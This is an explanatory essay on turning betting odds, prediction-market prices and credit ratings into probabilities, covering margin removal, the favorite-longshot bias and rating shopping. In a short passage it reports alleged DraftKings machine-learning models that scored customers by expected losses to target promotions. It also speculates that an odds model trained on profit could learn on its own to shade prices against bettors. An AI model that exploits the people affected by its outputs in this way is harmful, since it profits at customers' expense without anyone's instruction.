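The most recent evidence is the least direct. Whelan collected a year of weekly figures for New York State's three biggest sportsbooks, FanDuel, DraftKings and BetMGM, which the state requires to publish the total amount bet and their gross profit. If they balanced their books, profit should be a steady share of the amount bet, but the share swung widely from week to week, and BetMGM lost money in one week of October 2024. A changing mix of bets could also move the share, because some bets carry higher margins than others, but it wouldn't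 easily produce a loss. The three firms' good and bad weeks tended to coincide, which suggests that their customers favor the same outcomes.

### Firms that follow the money

Whelan's description of the balanced-book theory as "completely wrong" fits the bookmakers in these records but is too strong for the whole industry. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the soccer betting market* distinguishes "position taking" bookmakers from "book balancing" ones. It compares one of each, Ladbrokes (a British firm with more than 2,800 betting shops) and SBOBet (an online bookmaker), across six major European leagues in the 2012/13 season.

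A position-taking firm has high margins and mostly casual customers, and it often refuses bets from people who seem too well informed. A balancing firm has low margins and high turnover, so it wants large bets even from winners. Pinnacle, a balancing firm, advertised that "winners are welcome." A balancing firm limits its exposure by shortening the odds on whatever attracts a sizeable bet and lengthening the odds on the alternatives.

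SBOBet changed its odds far more often than Ladbrokes, and its odds forecast the results better. Changes at SBOBet predicted later changes at Ladbrokes, but not the other way round. The study's explanation is that informed customers move SBOBet's odds by betting there, and that Ladbrokes then copies some of the information without having to accept their bets.

This seems to contradict Levitt, who found that the bookmaker predicted games better than its customers. The results probably differ because the customers do. Bets from casual fans carry little information, so a firm that serves them does better with its own estimate, but bets from professionals may carry more information than the bookmaker has. However, the comparison covers only one firm of each type, and the claim that SBOBet balances its book is inferred from how the company operates, not from records of its bets.

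Such firms may not be balancing in the strict sense either. A pure balancer would change its price by the same amount whether a €10,000 bet came from a tourist or a professional. But according to the study, odds should fall further when a large bet comes from a customer known to be skilled. A bookmaker that reacts this way is using the bet as evidence to revise its estimate.

Many bookmakers probably use both judgment and balancing to set odds, as Oxera suggests. They can offset some of their exposure through "wholesale bets" with other bookmakers. This weakens the link between exposure and odds, because a firm can pass on an unwanted position without changing its odds.

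A reader who wants a probability should therefore use the last odds before the event from a low-margin firm that accepts large bets from winning customers. In the comparison of SBOBet and Ladbrokes, closing odds at both firms forecast results better than odds from 24 hours earlier. If only a high-street price is available, the reader can check whether one side is a popular or local team. A bookmaker in another city has less reason to charge extra for that team, so a gap between the two prices suggests shading.

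In principle, running the halfway rule of Zhu and colleagues backward could undo the shading. Squaring the ratio a/(1 − a) for the bookmaker's price and dividing by the same ratio for the customers' average belief gives the ratio for the original estimate. For the earlier bill, a price of 71% and an average belief of 80% give the estimate of 60%. But if the average belief is actually 75%, the answer becomes 67%. Few outsiders know the average belief to within five points, so this method works better as a check on the direction of the drift than as a correction.

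### Take out the margin

Once it is clear whose view the odds reflect, the next step is to remove the overround, the amount by which the implied probabilities exceed 100%. For the tennis match, dividing 1 by each player's odds gives 84.2% for Sabalenka and 21.1% for Raducanu. These add up to 105.3%, so the overround is 5.3 percentage points.

The usual method is proportional scaling, which divides each implied probability by the total and here gives 80% and 20%. For the balanced book, these are exactly the shares of the money, because each implied probability is a stake divided by €950, the total is €1,000 divided by €950, and the €950 cancels. For the bookmaker who estimated 80% and took a 5% margin from each side, the same division gives exactly the bookmaker's estimate instead.

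Another method, equal subtraction, takes the same number of points from each side. The excess is 5.3 points, so each side loses about 2.6, leaving 81.6% and 18.4%. This suits a bookmaker who adds the same number of points to every outcome. That markup takes a much bigger proportional cut from bets on the outsider.

The odds also set rough limits on the bookmaker's estimate. The bookmaker would expect to lose on bets on Sabalenka if it thought her chance was above 84.2%, and on bets on Raducanu if it thought hers was above 21.1%. It avoids both if its estimate of Sabalenka's chance is between 78.9% and 84.2%. A small overround makes this range narrow, so the choice of method makes little difference. The limits can fail if the bookmaker turns away skilled customers or offers a generous price to attract new customers.

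### Shin's correction for insiders

In H. S. Shin's model, a bookmaker takes a larger proportional margin on outsiders because some customers may know the result in advance, and their winning bets cost the bookmaker most at long odds. A winning €10 bet costs the bookmaker less than €2 on Sabalenka but €37.50 on Raducanu.

Suppose customers stake €1 in total. A share z comes from insiders who know the winner, and the rest comes from customers who divide their money in proportion to the true probabilities. Let p be the true probability of an outcome and q its implied probability in the odds. If that outcome wins, all the insiders have backed it, so it carries z + (1 − z)p of the money, and the bookmaker pays out that amount divided by q. Because the outcome wins with probability p, it adds

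p(z + (1 − z)p)/q

to the expected payout. The bookmaker wants the smallest total payout across all outcomes, but competition limits Q, the sum of its implied probabilities. The solution is to make each q proportional to the square root of p(z + (1 − z)p).

With no insiders, z is zero and the prices are proportional to the true probabilities. If all the money came from insiders, z would be 1 and the prices would follow the square-root rule that Oxera cites. For values in between, the model raises the prices of longshots proportionally more than the prices of favorites.

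To work backward from the odds, the model also assumes that competition drives the bookmaker's expected profit to zero. Then q² = Q × p(z + (1 − z)p) for every outcome, and solving for p gives

p = (√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/Q) − z)/(2(1 − z)).

Nobody observes z, so the usual procedure is to try different values until the probabilities add up to 1. For the tennis match, this happens at z = 5.4%, which gives probabilities of 81.6% and 18.4%.

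Equal subtraction gave the same answers, as it always does when there are only two outcomes. Subtracting one player's equation from the other's leaves the difference between the squared prices on the left, which equals Q times the gap between the prices. Because the two true probabilities add up to 1, the right side simplifies to Q times the gap between them, whatever z is. The two gaps are therefore equal, and the only way to keep the gap while bringing the total down to 1 is to take the same number of points from each price.

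With more than two outcomes, the methods differ. Oxera's table of odds on which team would win Germany's group at the 2006 World Cup makes a useful test, because it includes a betting exchange with a much smaller margin. The table below applies each method to the high-street odds. The last column scales the exchange's odds proportionally, after its commission. (Germany's 1.44 is probably 4/9 in fractional odds, or 1.444, which reproduces Oxera's overround of 11.5%.)

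| Team | High-street odds | Implied | Proportional | Equal subtraction | Shin | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.44 | 69.2% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Poland | 4.50 | 22.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 20.6% |
| Ecuador | 7.50 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Costa Rica | 15.00 | 6.7% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Proportional scaling puts Germany 3.5 points below the exchange, Poland slightly below it, and the other two teams above it. Shin's method and equal subtraction are about equally close to the exchange overall, and both are clearly closer than proportional scaling. The table illustrates how the methods differ but doesn't prove which is best, because it covers only one group in one tournament and the exchange price isn't the true probability either.

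Shin's method gives z = 4% here. The model attributes the whole overround to insiders, but Oxera attributes most of the difference between the shops and the exchange to the cost of running shops. The estimate therefore does not show that 4% of the money came from people who knew who would win a World Cup group a month before it began. In a market like this, z is better treated as a number that spreads the margin sensibly than as a measure of insider trading.

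Equal subtraction can even give extreme outsiders a negative probability, which Shin's formula can't do. Whelan's examples include Wales at 200/1 to win the 2026 Six Nations rugby tournament, an implied probability of 0.5%. If the overround on the six teams were 6%, equal subtraction would take one percentage point from each and leave Wales with a probability of minus 0.5%.

The choice of method therefore matters most when the overround is large and the field includes strong favorites and long shots. With two evenly matched players, all three methods give 50%. For the tennis match, using 80% when the right answer is 81.6% adds only 0.00025 to the expected Brier score. Treating the share of money bet on an outcome as its probability can add far more. In the soccer example, where 80% of the money is on "over" and the true chance is 50%, it would add 0.09.

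No method of removing the margin also removes shading. If a bookmaker has raised the price of a home-town team by two points, scaling or subtraction will leave most of that increase in place. The methods also don't remove errors that customers and bookmakers share, the best known of which is the mispricing of long outsiders.

### AI on the odds and on the customer

Bookmakers now use AI both to set odds and to choose who receives offers. Kambi, which supplies odds and betting software to other bookmakers, said its AI platform proved itself at the World Cup and helped its second-quarter results (Covers, *Kambi Reports Q2 Growth After AI Powers World Cup Betting*, 2026). Revenue for the quarter rose 13% to €45.9 million (Mamudi, *Kambi sees World Cup boost as revenue climbs 13% in Q2 2026*, 2026).

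Revenue is weak evidence that the odds were accurate. A World Cup brings in more bets whatever prices a firm sets, and a supplier can also earn more by setting prices that exploit customers better. A direct test would be to remove the margin from Kambi's closing odds and a rival's for the same matches, then compare the Brier scores of the resulting probabilities.

If developers train such a model on match results, its output is an estimate to which the bookmaker can add a margin, but if they train it on the bookmaker's profit, it could learn to shade prices toward popular teams without anyone telling it to. This is an inference from the economics of bookmaking, not a finding about Kambi. *Kambi Unveils Rebrand After Big World Cup* (Mullan, 2026) describes the company's strategy as built around AI and network scale. If many bookmakers buy odds from one supplier, matching prices from five of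 them may reflect only one estimate.

*The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (Defector, 2026) describes how DraftKings made predictions about its customers. It recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with former employees. Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, said his job was to test a machine-learning model on real casino customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score, known internally as "elasticity." Customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives. Butts described the core question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?"

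A customer filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts on September 30, drawing mostly on the *Times* report. The complaint, as summarized in *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026), alleges that DraftKings began building the casino model in mid-2023 and similar models for sports betting at about the same time. The casino model allegedly used dozens of data points, including how often customers played, their daily balances and how much they typically lost relative to what they bet. It also used a separate model of how likely each customer was to stop gambling. A higher score meant a larger expected loss for each promotion offered.

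No court has ruled on these allegations, and the company denies wrongdoing. Its chief responsible gambling officer, Lori Kalani, told the *Times* that the tools were no different from other companies' marketing. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that DraftKings gave three lawmakers the same denial in November but withheld its loss and revenue figures. Those figures would help settle the dispute, because the allegation concerns how much customers lose in response to offers. Massachusetts is investigating, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026), and regulators in Maine are monitoring the case.

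If the account is right, the model did not need to predict any game. A casino already knows the odds of its blackjack and slot machines, but not how its customers will behave. Similarly, a sportsbook could estimate matches well and post fair odds while its most valuable predictions are about who will keep betting, in which case testing the odds for drift would reveal no problem.

Promotions can mislead anyone reading a probability from a betting app. The plaintiff received offers that included profit boosts, which raise the winnings on a bet. If the posted odds are 1.90 on each side of a match and one customer gets a 25% boost on one side, the profit on a €1 bet rises from €0.90 to about €1.13. The odds on that side become 2.125, and the implied probability falls from 52.6% to 47.1%, even though nothing about the match has changed. The two implied probabilities now add up to 99.7%. A total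 below 100% at a single bookmaker is a good reason to look for the ordinary odds before calculating a probability.

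## Correct market prices for the favorite-longshot bias

The favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less than bets on likely ones, is the best-documented error that bookmakers and their customers share. It also appears on prediction markets, where no bookmaker sets the price. Anyone who reads a 5-cent contract as a 5% chance, or trains an AI model on such prices, copies the error.

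### From returns to probabilities

If contracts that pay $1 and cost 5 cents win 4% of the time, buyers get back an average of 4 cents for every 5 they spend, a loss of 20%. The same calculation in reverse gives the chance:

true chance = price × (1 + average return).

If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 19.35% on average, the contracts win about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8065). This calculation works only if the loss excludes fees and buyers hold their contracts until the result is known.

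*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports a loss of 19.35% across all purchases below 10 cents on the exchange Polymarket, so the figure doesn't measure the loss on 5-cent contracts specifically. The average price of these purchases was 1.17 cents. At that price, a 19.35% loss implies that a contract had about a 0.94% chance of paying out, so the price overstated the chance by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

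The formula can also mislead if the return is an average over contracts with different prices. Suppose there are equal numbers of 1-cent contracts, which never win, and 9-cent contracts, which win 12% of the time. Their returns are −100% and +33%, which average −33%, so cheap contracts look overpriced. But the average price is 5 cents and the average chance of winning is 6%, so prices are a point too low on average. Similarly, when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every Polymarket contract equal weight, those below 10 cents lost 6.30% but won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. The formula is safest within a narrow band of prices.

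### Losses on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, studied 46,282 contracts with at least $1,000 of trading each on Kalshi, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded each contract's last price before the market closed and, where possible, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier, for a total of 313,972 prices across the "yes" and "no" sides. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees, while those above 50 cents earned a small profit.

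The market's error was small in percentage points, even though it produced a 60% loss. In the paper's example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average. Whoever takes the other side pays 95 cents for a contract that wins 97% of the time, and gains 2.1% on average. The average of the two returns is −19%, even though one trader's 2-cent loss is the other's 2-cent gain. The −20% average return before fees in the Kalshi data arises in much the same way.

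Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the profits on "yes" contracts. The expected profit in cents was about 0.034 times the price, minus 1.74. A 5-cent contract therefore loses about 1.6 cents on average, which implies a 3.4% chance of "yes", while the 1.5-cent average gain at 95 cents implies 96.5%. The expected profit is zero at about 51 cents. At 1 cent the line implies a negative probability, so it is poorly suited to correcting the prices of very cheap contracts.

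For contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the nominees for one Oscar, the fitted line is below zero at every price from 1 to 99 cents, which means "yes" was overpriced, much as it would be with a bookmaker's overround. A correction therefore has to allow for this general overpricing of "yes" as well as for the favorite-longshot bias.

Heavy trading didn't eliminate the bias. It was largest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but hardly differed among the other four fifths. The bias seemed to weaken over time, with the slope of the line falling from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025.

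### Makers and takers

Every trade on an exchange like Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, a taker could buy "yes" for 32 cents or "no" for 72 cents. The 72-cent offer came from makers who wanted to buy "yes" for 28 cents, since the two sides' payments must add up to the $1 prize. Someone who thought 32 cents was too much could become a maker by offering 30 cents for "yes", at the risk that nobody would accept.

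The last traded price can therefore jump from 28 to 32 cents just because a hurried buyer follows a hurried seller. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, 30 cents here, avoids this problem but may also be easy to move. In this market, $33.60 was enough to buy every "yes" contract offered at 32 cents, after which the price was 33 cents.

Makers lost an average of 9.64% per contract, and takers lost 31.46% after fees. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Takers did worse partly because they paid higher prices and fees and partly because they bought more of the cheapest contracts. But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so impatience can't fully explain the bias.

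The Polymarket data show the same ranking. With equal weight for each contract, purchases below 10 cents lost 3.50% when the buyer was the maker and 31.17% when the buyer was the taker. Weighted by money, the gap was much smaller, at 17.56% and 22.17%. (Jonathan Becker's 2026 paper on Kalshi, which Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite, also separates "yes" purchases from "no" purchases, which is the natural way to look for a taste for "yes" among takers.)

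### Count by contract, event or dollar

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They valued each purchase as though the buyer had held it until the contract settled. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on how they averaged the results. In the table, an "event" is a group of related contracts, such as those for each candidate in an election, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

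| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.30% (−8.38 to −4.22) | +0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) |
| Each event | +4.09% (1.29 to 6.90) | +0.39% (0.35 to 0.44) |
| Each dollar | −19.35% (−46.99 to +8.30) | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |

The average longshot return, and even its sign, can depend on whether each contract or each event gets equal weight. Suppose one event has a single 5-cent contract with a 6% chance of paying out, so buyers gain 20% on average. Another event has nine 5-cent contracts, each with a 4% chance, so buyers lose 20% on average. The average return is −16% across the ten contracts but zero across the two events. On Polymarket, longshot returns were lower in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money.

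The dollar-weighted loss is the most striking number, but it is also the least certain. Its interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no loss. A few large events can dominate a dollar-weighted average, because one winning longshot bought at 1 cent repays the cost of 100 losing ones.

The bias also doesn't appear in every category. In crypto and politics, longshots lost money and favorites made money whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted returns by contract or by dollar. Sports was the clearest exception, with longshots earning 2.43% by contract and 18.11% by dollar, though both intervals include zero. Correcting a Polymarket sports price for a general favorite-longshot bias would probably make it less accurate. In weather, longshots lost 25.15% by contract but gained 24.74% by dollar.

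For someone who wants probabilities and doesn't plan to bet, errors in the middle of the price range matter most. With each contract weighted equally, those in the band starting at 35 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those in the band starting at 60 cents won 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was never more than about half a point. An error of 7.3 points adds about 0.005 to the expected Brier score, while half a point adds 0.00003. Moderate favorites therefore make the forecasts much less accurate than longshots do, although longshots dominate the returns.

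### Why longshots cost too much

According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) treated whether bettors misjudge the odds or love risk as the central question about the bias. Someone might pay 5 cents for a 4% chance of winning $1 because they mistakenly think the chance is 6%, or because they know it is 4% but enjoy the possibility of winning 20 times their stake and accept the expected loss.

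Prices alone can't easily settle this, because both kinds of buyer push the price in the same direction, so Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked at who was buying. Each month, they ranked accounts by how strongly they had favored longshots over the previous six months, after adjusting for differences such as trading volume and choice of category. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, so the habit persisted. But they lost 21.96% on those purchases, close to the 20.33% that the others lost. This counts against the idea that a distinct group of thrill-seekers sustains the bias and bears its losses. It doesn't rule out a mild taste for longshots among traders in general.

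Misjudged odds explain the middle of the price range better than the ends. On Polymarket, contracts in every price band from 4 cents to just under 50 cents won less often than their prices implied, and those from 50 cents upward won more often. This would happen if people overrate small chances and underrate large ones. But such theories usually predict the biggest mistakes at the extremes, where Polymarket's errors were smallest. They also don't obviously explain why sports would be different.

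Another explanation, from Bürgi and colleagues, starts with disagreement among traders. In their model, traders with the most extreme beliefs become takers because they would rather pay a few cents more than risk missing the trade. But disagreement alone doesn't fit the Kalshi data. If beliefs were correct on average, makers should earn their best returns on cheap contracts, and they lost money on them. The model fits if the average belief also lies about 9% of the way from the truth toward 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 5% has an average belief of about 9%. A shift of 6% to 12% of the way toward 50% fits nearly as well, so modest misjudgment is enough.

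Whelan's related explanation for bookmakers combines disagreement among bettors with bookmakers' dislike of risk. Winning bets on outsiders cost the bookmaker the most. In Shin's model this matters because of insiders, but a bookmaker who dislikes risk also wants a larger margin on outsiders, and because bettors disagree, some will still accept the worse odds. Comparing events could help distinguish the two explanations, since the bias should be larger where somebody could know the result in advance if insiders are the cause, and where one outcome could cost the bookmaker a large share of its capital if dislike of risk is the cause.

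Fees produce some of the same pattern. Before May 2025, Kalshi charged takers $0.07 × P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. That is about a third of a cent at both 5 and 95 cents, but it is 6.7% of the 5-cent price and 0.35% of the 95-cent price. Takers would therefore lose about 6% on 5-cent contracts even if prices were perfectly accurate. That loss is roughly a tenth of the actual loss on cheap contracts. Longshots on Polymarket also lost 5.20% by contract in markets with no reported fee.

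The cost of tying up money may matter more for distant events. Suppose a contract that closes in a year costs 5 cents but has a true chance of 2%. A trader who buys "no" for 95 cents expects to receive 98 cents, a gain of 3.2%. If a bank pays 4%, the trader has little reason to correct the price. But on Polymarket, losses on longshots were no smaller in events where traders could use the same collateral for several contracts, which should have made such corrections cheaper. This is only weak evidence because it compares different events.

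Even near closing, high risk and small markets make the bias less attractive to exploit. Kalshi's makers earned 2.6% on contracts at 50 cents or more, with a standard deviation of 33% per contract. The median contract attracted about $9,000 in total. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders may not have known about the pattern, in which case it could fade now that researchers have published it.

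Correcting prices doesn't require knowing what causes the bias, since the correction uses only the relationship between past prices and outcomes. But the cause affects how long the correction will stay accurate. A bias that comes from fees could change when the exchange changes its fees, as Kalshi did when it started charging makers after April 2025.

### A million well-calibrated questions

A much larger study seems to contradict all this. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead (*PNAS*, 2026) analyzed about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding, that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time.

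However, the study found errors in some areas. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version, reports good calibration "despite systematic biases." Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

Errors in opposite directions cancel when researchers pool contracts on different subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents won about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% of the time in weather. In a mixture of 30% political and 70% weather contracts, that price would look perfectly calibrated, even though it was too low for politics and too high for weather.

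How large the bias looks also depends on the measure. The 5-cent contract that loses its buyers 40% is only two points from the diagonal on a calibration chart, a gap few readers would notice. So the large study's conclusion that prices are good probabilities on the whole is consistent with the betting studies' finding that cheap contracts are bad purchases.

Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good overall calibration is weak evidence of how much information a market's prices contain. A price can also be biased and still contain more information than the alternatives. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared five years of Kalshi prices with public forecasts for seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast.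 Discarding such a price because of its bias would be a mistake when a correction might remove the bias.

### Fit the correction

Le's method starts from resolved contracts and fits a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price.

A single outcome is either yes or no and has no finite log-odds, so the fit is a logistic regression, which finds the a and b that make the actual outcomes most likely. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price needs no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and the correction moves them toward 0% or 100%, the usual remedy for the favorite-longshot bias. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The intercept a raises or lowers all the probabilities and can account for a tilt toward "yes."

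Le used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For a political contract on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, b was 1.83. With a equal to zero, a 70-cent price then becomes

0.70^1.83 / (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83) ≈ 83%.

The next table applies Le's Kalshi slopes to a 70-cent price in each category, again with a set to zero.

| Category | Last hour | 24–48 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
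|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 71% | 69% |

These numbers show why a correction needs both the category and the time to closing, but they shouldn't be applied as they stand because they leave out the intercept, which can reverse the direction of the correction. With b at 1.2, a 70-cent price becomes 73% if the intercept a is zero, but 67% if a is −0.3.

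The political slopes also depend heavily on the weighting. On Kalshi, Le found an average slope of 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. A slope of 1.74 corrects a price of 70 cents to 81%, while a slope of 1.19 corrects it to 73%. This may help explain why Bürgi and colleagues found that politics had one of the weaker biases on the same exchange. They counted each contract's price once per day, whatever the amount traded, and looked only at the last ten days. Someone who plans to correct one midpoint price per contract should fit the line to one midpoint price per contract, so that the past data resemble the prices being corrected.

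"Politics" may be too broad a category. Le's slopes ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College, and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. But splitting the data further leaves fewer events in each group, and the number of trades can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result. When Le allowed for this dependence, the standard errors of the slopes were roughly 50 times as large as when every trade counted as independent, and about half of the variation between groups turned out to be noise.

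A sensible compromise is to pull each group's slope toward the average of similar groups, more strongly when the group has few events. Suppose a group's slope is estimated at 1.8 from a handful of events, and similar groups average 1.2. The halfway slope of 1.5 converts a 70-cent price to a probability of 78%, compared with 82% at a slope of 1.8 and 73% at 1.2.

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so these slopes aren't reliable for the cheapest longshots. Applying the formula to a 1-cent contract is a guess, and the price may be 1 cent only because the exchange doesn't allow anything lower.

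If the contracts cover mutually exclusive outcomes, the corrected probabilities must add up to 100%. For example, if three candidates trade at 60, 30 and 10 cents, with b at 1.5 and a at zero, the formula gives 64.8%, 21.9% and 3.6%, which total 90.2%. Dividing each by the total gives about 72%, 24% and 4%.

Correcting prices can often improve accuracy only slightly. In Le's breakdown of the Brier score for Kalshi, miscalibration accounted for 0.024 of the 0.119 total in politics and 0.001 or less in every other category. A perfect correction based only on price and category couldn't lower the scores by more than these amounts. One that also used the time to closing might, because errors early and late in a contract's life can cancel out in the category's average.

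### Test it on later prices

A fitted line nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it, so a fair test estimates a and b from older events and compares the Brier scores of the raw and corrected prices on later ones. All contracts on the same event should fall on the same side of the dividing date. The confidence interval for the difference in scores should come from resampling whole events, because resampling single trades would make it far too narrow.

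Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, ran such a test on markets for the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Their data covered 2,189 events, each with several temperature ranges to bet on. In the data from December 2025 to May 2026, contracts at 10 cents or less were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak temperature, by about 0.9 percentage points at 48 hours. The larger error came six hours before the peak, when contracts between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied, contrary to the classic pattern.

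They fitted a flexible curve to the same months and tested it on July's 310 events. It did not significantly improve any of three scores. The logarithmic score, where lower is better, fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445. Most of the contracts were already close to calibrated, and the curve used the price but not the time to the peak, so it could hardly fix an error that appeared only in the last hours. The overpricing seems to have continued in July, when buying "no" against the late favorites would have returned about 51% after fees. That estimate is based on 184 trades, has an interval from 2% to 103%, and excludes the gap between buying and selling prices.

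The raw price is better than a correction that fails this test. A correction that passes still needs regular retesting, because Le leaves open whether the slopes are stable over time. Le's model also predicted the slope poorly for a category it hadn't seen, so a new kind of market should start without a correction.

The same caution applies to a new platform. Le found political prices too close to 50% on both exchanges, but the extra error in large political trades held up only on Kalshi. The two exchanges also differ in fees and customers. Studies can also measure time differently. Le counted hours until the contract closed, while Qiu and Qiu counted hours until the temperature peaked.

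Applying Le's Kalshi slope of 1.20, for weather contracts several days from closing, to an 85-cent Polymarket contract six hours before the peak would raise the probability from 85% to 89%. If the true chance was 75%, as the average error in that range suggests, the correction would nearly double the expected Brier penalty from the mispricing, from 0.010 to 0.019.

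## Read ratings that are paid for or picked by the party being rated

Unlike a bookmaker, whose customers bet on the outcome, a credit rating agency is usually paid by the borrower whose debt it rates, and the borrower wants a high rating. The borrower may also see several ratings and choose which ones to make public. Companies that build AI models are in a similar position on the best-known public ranking of those models.

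### What a credit rating claims

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most letter grades into smaller steps called notches. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade."

A reader has to use past default rates to turn a credit grade into a probability. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites S&P's historical averages, which show that 0.51% of BBB bonds defaulted over three years, against 1.17% of BBB− bonds. If an agency gives BBB to a bond that deserves BBB−, a reader who trusts the grade will put the risk at less than half its true level.

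That error adds only 0.00004 to the expected Brier score. It is also hard to detect in the default record. 1,000 such bonds would produce about 12 defaults in three years instead of 5, but a mild recession could cause the same increase. Researchers therefore often compare ratings with one another or with bond prices.

Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the big agencies have charged the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt. This can raise the published rating in two ways. An agency that wants to keep a client may quote a grade above its own estimate, which economists call catering. In ratings shopping, every agency may give its honest estimate, but the issuer publishes only the best one. Skreta and Veldkamp's slides for *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2008) quote Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, who said that a bank unhappy with Moody's could "try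 its luck with a competitor like S&P."

### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose two agencies rate the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The higher of their two ratings, x and y, is the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

The average of the two ratings is unbiased, so any bias comes from the second term, which is half the gap between them. The difference x − y is normal with a standard deviation of σ√2, and its average size is about 0.80 times that, or 1.13σ. The higher rating is therefore too high by 0.56σ on average. With three agencies, the highest rating is too high by 0.85σ. If σ is one notch, picking the better of two ratings gains the issuer a little over half a notch on average, even though both agencies are honest.

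An issuer can get most of this gain without paying for two ratings every time. Suppose the issuer accepts the first rating if it is at least as good as the bond deserves, and otherwise gets a second and publishes the better one. The published rating is still 0.48σ too high on average, even though the issuer approaches only one agency half the time.

Errors that the agencies share don't help the issuer choose between them. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 0.56σ to 0.28σ. The shared part of the error can still mislead investors badly, but selection doesn't cause it.

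In the model of Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), issuers see several ratings and disclose only the most favorable before auctioning the asset. Issuers gain little by shopping for ratings of simple assets, because agencies agree closely about them, but shopping becomes worthwhile once assets are complex enough for ratings to differ more. This could explain why ratings inflation became a serious problem only in the 2000s, although issuers had paid for ratings for decades. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse, as the increase from 0.56σ to 0.85σ suggests. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but in the model it can also destroy the market for information.

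An investor who knew that the issuer had seen two ratings could subtract 0.56σ, but usually only the issuer and the agencies know how many ratings the issuer saw.

### When reputation restrains an agency

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) combines catering and shopping in one model and adds investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, the agency weighs the business it gains from a generous rating against the reputation it loses if investors catch it.

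Reputation is enough to deter an agency from inflating a rating when the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a generous rating brings in an extra $1 million, and an agency caught inflating would lose $20 million of future business. Inflating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. *The Credit Ratings Game* implies that agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting or when agencies expect little damage to their reputation, and both may be true in a boom. Few bonds default in a boom, so a bad rating takes longer to come to light. In *Ratings Quality Over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also tie the value of reputation to fee income and competition for analysts, which change over the cycle.

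Competition between agencies isn't an obvious fix either. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve investors worse than one with the same rating policy, because the issuer can shop between them for the more favorable rating.

### Tests on bonds and mortgage-era securities

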